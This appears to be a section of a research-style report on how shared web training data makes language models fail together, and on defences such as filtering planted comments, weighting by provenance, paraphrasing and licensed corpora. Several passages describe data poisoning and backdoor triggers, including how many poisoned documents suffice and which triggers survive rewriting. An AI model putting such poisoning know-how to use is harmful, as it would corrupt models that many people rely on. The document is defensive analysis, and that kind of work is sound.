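Closed developers also improve their models with private user feedback and conversation logs, which developers of open models generally lack, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024. This is less true of companies that release weights and also run popular chat services, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. If users recognise that an answer is false, their feedback can help the developer train it away. Feedback is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary users don't type the trigger.

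Private post-training can make rival closed models behave differently, and open weights let even more people do their own post-training. Both are better than everyone using a single model, but only for faults that post-training can correct.

### Ten organisations

Suppose ten hospitals use language models to answer staff questions about medicines. In one arrangement, all ten use the same closed model. In the other, they use five separately pretrained models, three closed and two open-weight, with two hospitals using each. Every model is wrong on 1% of questions, and a tenth of those errors come from shared web text.

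Over 10,000 questions, the single model makes 100 mistakes, and each one affects all ten hospitals. With five models, about ten questions produce a mistake at every hospital, and on about 440 others one model (very occasionally two) gets it wrong, usually affecting two hospitals. The average hospital sees the same number of mistakes either way, but diversity replaces most of the mistakes that affect everyone with a larger number that affect only a few hospitals. Patients with the same problem may then get different advice in different places. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* describes two opposite worries, that one model can exclude the same people everywhere and that many equally accurate models can make outcomes vary too much.

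Now suppose that hundreds of websites have copied a wrong dose for a rarely used drug, and the error was in the snapshots that all five developers used. If every model learned it, all ten hospitals get the wrong dose in both arrangements. But the beta-factor model's all-or-nothing assumption is too pessimistic here. The NRC prefers the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities to two, three or more components failing from one cause. It needs records of past joint failures, which nobody has for language models. A simpler assumption is that each model had a 60% chance of learning the wrong dose, independently of the others.

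| | One closed model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary question** | | |
| All ten hospitals wrong | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least one hospital wrong | 1% | 4.5% |
| Average number wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Question about the drug** | | |
| All ten hospitals wrong | 60% | 8% |
| At least one hospital wrong | 60% | 99% |
| Average number wrong | 6 | 6 |

Even with a fault in the shared data, using five models cuts the chance of a complete failure from 60% to 8% (0.6⁵), but it also makes it almost certain that at least one hospital gets the wrong dose. If the five models were fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model, either all five or none would have learned the wrong dose, unless fine-tuning happened to correct it. The ten hospitals would then face a 60% chance of complete failure again, as in the first column.

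The hospitals with five models are also more likely to discover the error. In about 91% of cases, some have the right dose and some the wrong one, so comparing answers would reveal a problem. Hospitals that all use the same model would agree with one another, which might reassure them. Using five models has this advantage only if the hospitals compare their answers, and a comparison wouldn't tell them which dose is correct.

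If the ten hospitals share a closed model, one company can correct the error for all of them in a day, perhaps by adding a filter, but they have to wait until it acts. In the mixed group, six hospitals depend on three closed developers, each of which has to learn about the error and fix it. The four hospitals with open weights have to replace or correct their own copies and repeat any fine-tuning. In the meantime, a hospital whose model gives the wrong dose could switch to another model in the group that gives the right one. The mixed group would probably find the mistake sooner but take longer to remove it everywhere.

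## What would make models depend less on the same web text?

Training models on different text is the only complete remedy, but the largest openly licensed collection has about an eighth as much text as FineWeb. Filters and rewriting can keep particular kinds of planted text out of a model, but developers who all adopt the same filter will miss the same planted text. Buying from several suppliers protects against faults that only one of them has.

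### Buying from different suppliers

Engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. Airbus used two programs to control the wing flaps of its A310 airliner, and Swedish railways ran pairs of programs that turned the signals red if their results differed. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

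The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same test is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. The measured failure rates imply about 126 joint failures in a million tests, but there were 1,255. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those 323 inputs. Chance alone would have produced less than one such coincidence.

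In one of the subtler shared mistakes, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge, not the specification. They had let the students consult any reference book because two companies might also use the same one.

About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's study occurred in more than one program. They thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that testing might catch unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. The second explanation would fit benchmark results for language models, in which the errors of more accurate models match more often.

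*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Twenty-three closed and open-weight models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

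Majority voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while groups of three that voted on each answer averaged 131 failures. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, very close to that maximum, so voting had removed the unusual faults but not the common one.

This experiment shows that a buyer can't assume that models from different suppliers will fail independently, but it can't show whether shared training data caused the common fault. Ron and colleagues list shared data as a possible cause along with the shared specification, and the students also failed together without having learned from a web corpus. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't assume that separate designs will differ enough. They look for ways several parts could fail together and change the designs to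 prevent them. For shared web text, that means changing the data or how developers process it.

### Checking the data

Checksums protect image datasets, but they add little to Common Crawl because it doesn't edit its snapshots after release. They also can't detect a page that was already bad when it was crawled.

Graf and colleagues propose several checks for text that strangers add to other people's pages, though they haven't tested them.

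**Handling comments separately.** Current filters evaluate whole pages, so a developer could remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately by quality or age. Removing them would block planted comments completely but also lose some useful discussion. It would not stop a network of fake news sites, whose owners write the articles themselves.

**Weighting by provenance.** A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These make up only about 0.8% of crawled pages (3.4% have comments, and 23% of those are open), so the developer would lose little text. If the developer sampled them a tenth as often, an attacker would have to plant ten times as many comments to get the same number into training. This would help because the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. Models for small languages would benefit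 most, since an attacker can more easily saturate the little text available, but losing text would also hurt them most.

**Comparing snapshots.** A developer could compare versions of a page from different months and treat newly added comments as riskier. But a page crawled for the first time has no earlier version. The check would also flag every new honest comment on a busy page. A planted comment that stays online would no longer look new in the next snapshot, so the developer would have to keep a record of which comments it had flagged.

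Website software could block the same route earlier. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that the team counted, and 79% of the pages where people can comment without an account. When the team installed WordPress with its default settings, a script could post comments anonymously. If WordPress required an account by default and existing sites adopted that setting, planting comments would become harder on most open pages. This would protect every developer, including those with private crawlers. Attackers could still register accounts, so Graf and colleagues also suggest limits on posting speed and tools that spot repetitive comments.

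#### When everyone uses the same filter

Common Crawl now offers quality and topic labels from IBM's GneissWeb project with its archive, so anyone can select pages without training a classifier. But if a page gets a high score by mistake, the error affects every developer who relies on those labels.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose five developers filter the same snapshot. Each developer's private filter has a 20% chance of missing a given campaign, independently of the others. A better public filter has a 5% chance of missing it, but when that happens, all five developers miss it.

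| Filtering | Chance that a given developer misses the campaign | Chance that all five miss it | Chance that at least one misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private filters only | 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| Public filter only | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 1% | 0.002% | 3% |

The public filter is better for the average developer but makes it about 150 times as likely that all five miss the campaign. Developers do best if they use both public and private filters. In practice the gain would be smaller, because private filters often start from the same published rules and tend to miss the same pages.

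### Rewriting pages with a model

When a language model paraphrases web pages, planted claims survive far more often than backdoor triggers. Graf and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The trigger survived in only 7% of documents, so an attacker would need about 15 times as many poisoned documents, or roughly 3,700 instead of 250. Planted claims survived in 65%, so an attacker would need only about 1.5 times as many.

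The difference makes sense because a paraphrase should keep a passage's meaning, which includes false claims but not meaningless strings. The result may be less reassuring for backdoors with more natural triggers. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, ordinary text worked far better as a trigger than a rare string, and a rewriting model may be less likely to remove it.

Rewriting can also create a new shared weakness, because developers who use the same model to rewrite their text all get its mistakes, even if they started with different pages. For example, the model might change an unusual but correct drug dose to a more familiar wrong one wherever the dose appears. Developers who rewrite with their own models avoid this risk, though those models also learned from the web. Rewriting also makes problems harder to trace, because a search of the finished corpus won't find a planted sentence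 that the model has reworded.

### Using different text

The most direct remedy is to find text outside the general web. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 8 terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation.

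Those Llama models date from 2023, and the strongest models now train on far more text. At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile's 7.6 terabytes are roughly 1.9 trillion tokens. FineWeb's 2024 release has 15 trillion, and the training data of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 Pro has more than 10 trillion. Another open collection, Common Corpus, is almost as large as the Common Pile at 7.4 terabytes, but it covers more languages and so has much less English. Kandpal and colleagues report that models trained on the Common Pile clearly outperformed models trained on Common Corpus or on two smaller open collections. A developer avoiding the general web entirely would therefore have to train on much less text or use the same text many times.

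The Common Pile also takes some of its text from Common Crawl. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons licence, then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only those whose entire content had such a licence. The purpose was to respect copyright, but this is also a stricter check on provenance than any of the automatic filters described above. To be included, a network of fake news sites would have to adopt an open licence, publish enough to be among the largest domains and get past a human reviewer. The team also left out datasets written by language models because the legal status of that text is unclear, which closes one way that mistakes pass from one company's model to another's.

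Other shared errors would remain. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia, research papers, patents and government documents, and OpenAI and other companies collect much of the same material with their own crawlers. It also includes scanned books, and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a misread scan. OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, transcribed the collection's videos, so anyone else who transcribes speech with Whisper may get the same errors.

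Comparing Comma with Llama 1 could help show whether models choose the same wrong answers because they were trained on the same web pages, a question that benchmark studies have left open. The two models have similar accuracy, but most of Llama 1's text came from Common Crawl, while most of Comma's came from elsewhere. If they chose the same wrong answers about as often as two models trained mainly on Common Crawl, shared web pages would be a less likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because both were trained on Wikipedia and public code, but it would be easy to run because anyone can download the models.

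#### Licensed text and private crawls

Licensed text gives a developer material that competitors may not have, and outsiders can't easily add to a newspaper's archive. But a publisher has a financial incentive to sell the same archive to several companies, and any errors in it would then reach all of their models. It is impossible to tell how much licensing reduces the overlap today, because developers of closed models don't disclose how much licensed text they use.

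A developer that runs a private crawler doesn't depend on Common Crawl's archive, so it avoids quirks such as the old limit on page length and the unusual mix of sites between 2013 and 2015. But it still depends on the web, and it is much less protected against a campaign spread across thousands of pages, because each crawler will probably find some of them.

### Publishers leaving the archive

News publishers are meanwhile changing the shared archive by withdrawing from it. According to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out in April. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the trade group News/Media Alliance demands that Common Crawl delete articles when publishers ask and ban the use of its archive for AI. The group says this use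 undercuts publishers who want to sell licences to developers.

The June letter from Digital Content Next went further and demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping the protected content of the group's members. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the group also accused Common Crawl of confirming that it was removing articles and later saying that cost had prevented the removal. Common Crawl's director declined to comment on the letter but has denied misleading publishers. Common Crawl's public opt-out list includes the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites.

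Opting out mostly affects future snapshots. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) explains that the organisation can't edit its archive files without breaking their integrity, so it leaves opted-out addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by The Atlantic, which found that none of the archive's content files seemed to have changed since 2016. Developers can therefore still get these publishers' old articles from old snapshots and from derived corpora they have already downloaded.

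The loss matters most for new events. Suppose an archive would normally contain 1,000 pages about an event, 900 from edited news outlets and 100 from a propaganda network. If four-fifths of the edited pages disappear, 180 remain, and the network's share rises from 10% to 36% even though it has published nothing more. A model trained on the archive could then be more likely to learn a false claim about the event, because fewer accurate pages would counteract it. A simple backdoor would be no easier to plant, since the number of planted documents is the same.

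Measuring how much news Common Crawl has lost to blocking would require a count of its news pages rather than all pages. The crawler works to a monthly quota, so when a newspaper blocks it, pages from other sites can take the newspaper's place. The October snapshot shrank from 2.61 billion pages in 2025 to 2.16 billion in 2026, but the organisation gives no reason, and the size often changes from month to month.

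A large company can buy the missing articles, while a small company or an open-data project that relies on Common Crawl must do without them. Other public archives may not be able to supply them either. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local US news sites were limiting access by the Internet Archive, another nonprofit that preserves web pages.

If Common Crawl banned AI use, as the News/Media Alliance wants, developers who complied would have to stop using future snapshots. Most large developers would probably rely more on their own crawlers, but those visit the same web. Small developers would have the most trouble replacing the archive.

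### Naming snapshots and versions

Disclosure doesn't change what a model has learned, but it can make a fault much faster to trace. The European summaries name Common Crawl but not the snapshots used. If they named the snapshots, an investigator who found a planted page could immediately rule out every model trained only on snapshots taken before the page appeared.

Developers would also have to name the exact version of any derived corpus. The tarpit page that researchers found in FineWeb dates from early 2025, so it can't be in the 2024 release. If a developer disclosed only that it used "FineWeb", outsiders couldn't tell whether its model could have learned from the page. If a developer filtered the raw snapshots itself, investigators would also need the filter code to find out whether the page was kept.

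Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can use the same details, although they note that nobody has measured how much this helps. Publishing the list of snapshots behind a finished model carries little risk because those snapshots are already fixed. Filter code is riskier to publish because developers tend to reuse it.

The publishers' demands conflict with this kind of tracing. Common Crawl doesn't edit old snapshots, so an investigator can download exactly what a developer downloaded years earlier. If it deleted articles on request, some evidence of what models had learned from would be lost. Hiding addresses in the search tools already causes a smaller problem, because a search that finds nothing no longer shows that the page isn't in the archive.

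European privacy law may lead developers to keep better records. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for public consultation. The guidelines recommend that developers scrape reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate it before training. Timestamps would let a developer work out which version of a page it had used, and validation might catch some false claims. But the recommendations are meant to keep personal data accurate, so they would do more about a false accusation against a named person than about a wrong drug dose. The guidelines cover companies that scrape the web for AI training or reuse someone else's scraped dataset, but not organisations that only hold such datasets for others to use, which seems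 to leave out Common Crawl.

Some of the advice could make models less independent. The guidelines recommend reliable sources but also tell developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, which include many of the most reliable news sites. A developer that followed both recommendations could lose much of the professional journalism it hadn't licensed. The guidelines also suggest replacing some personal data with synthetic data, which is usually text written by a model. If several developers used the same model to generate it, their own models would share that model's mistakes.
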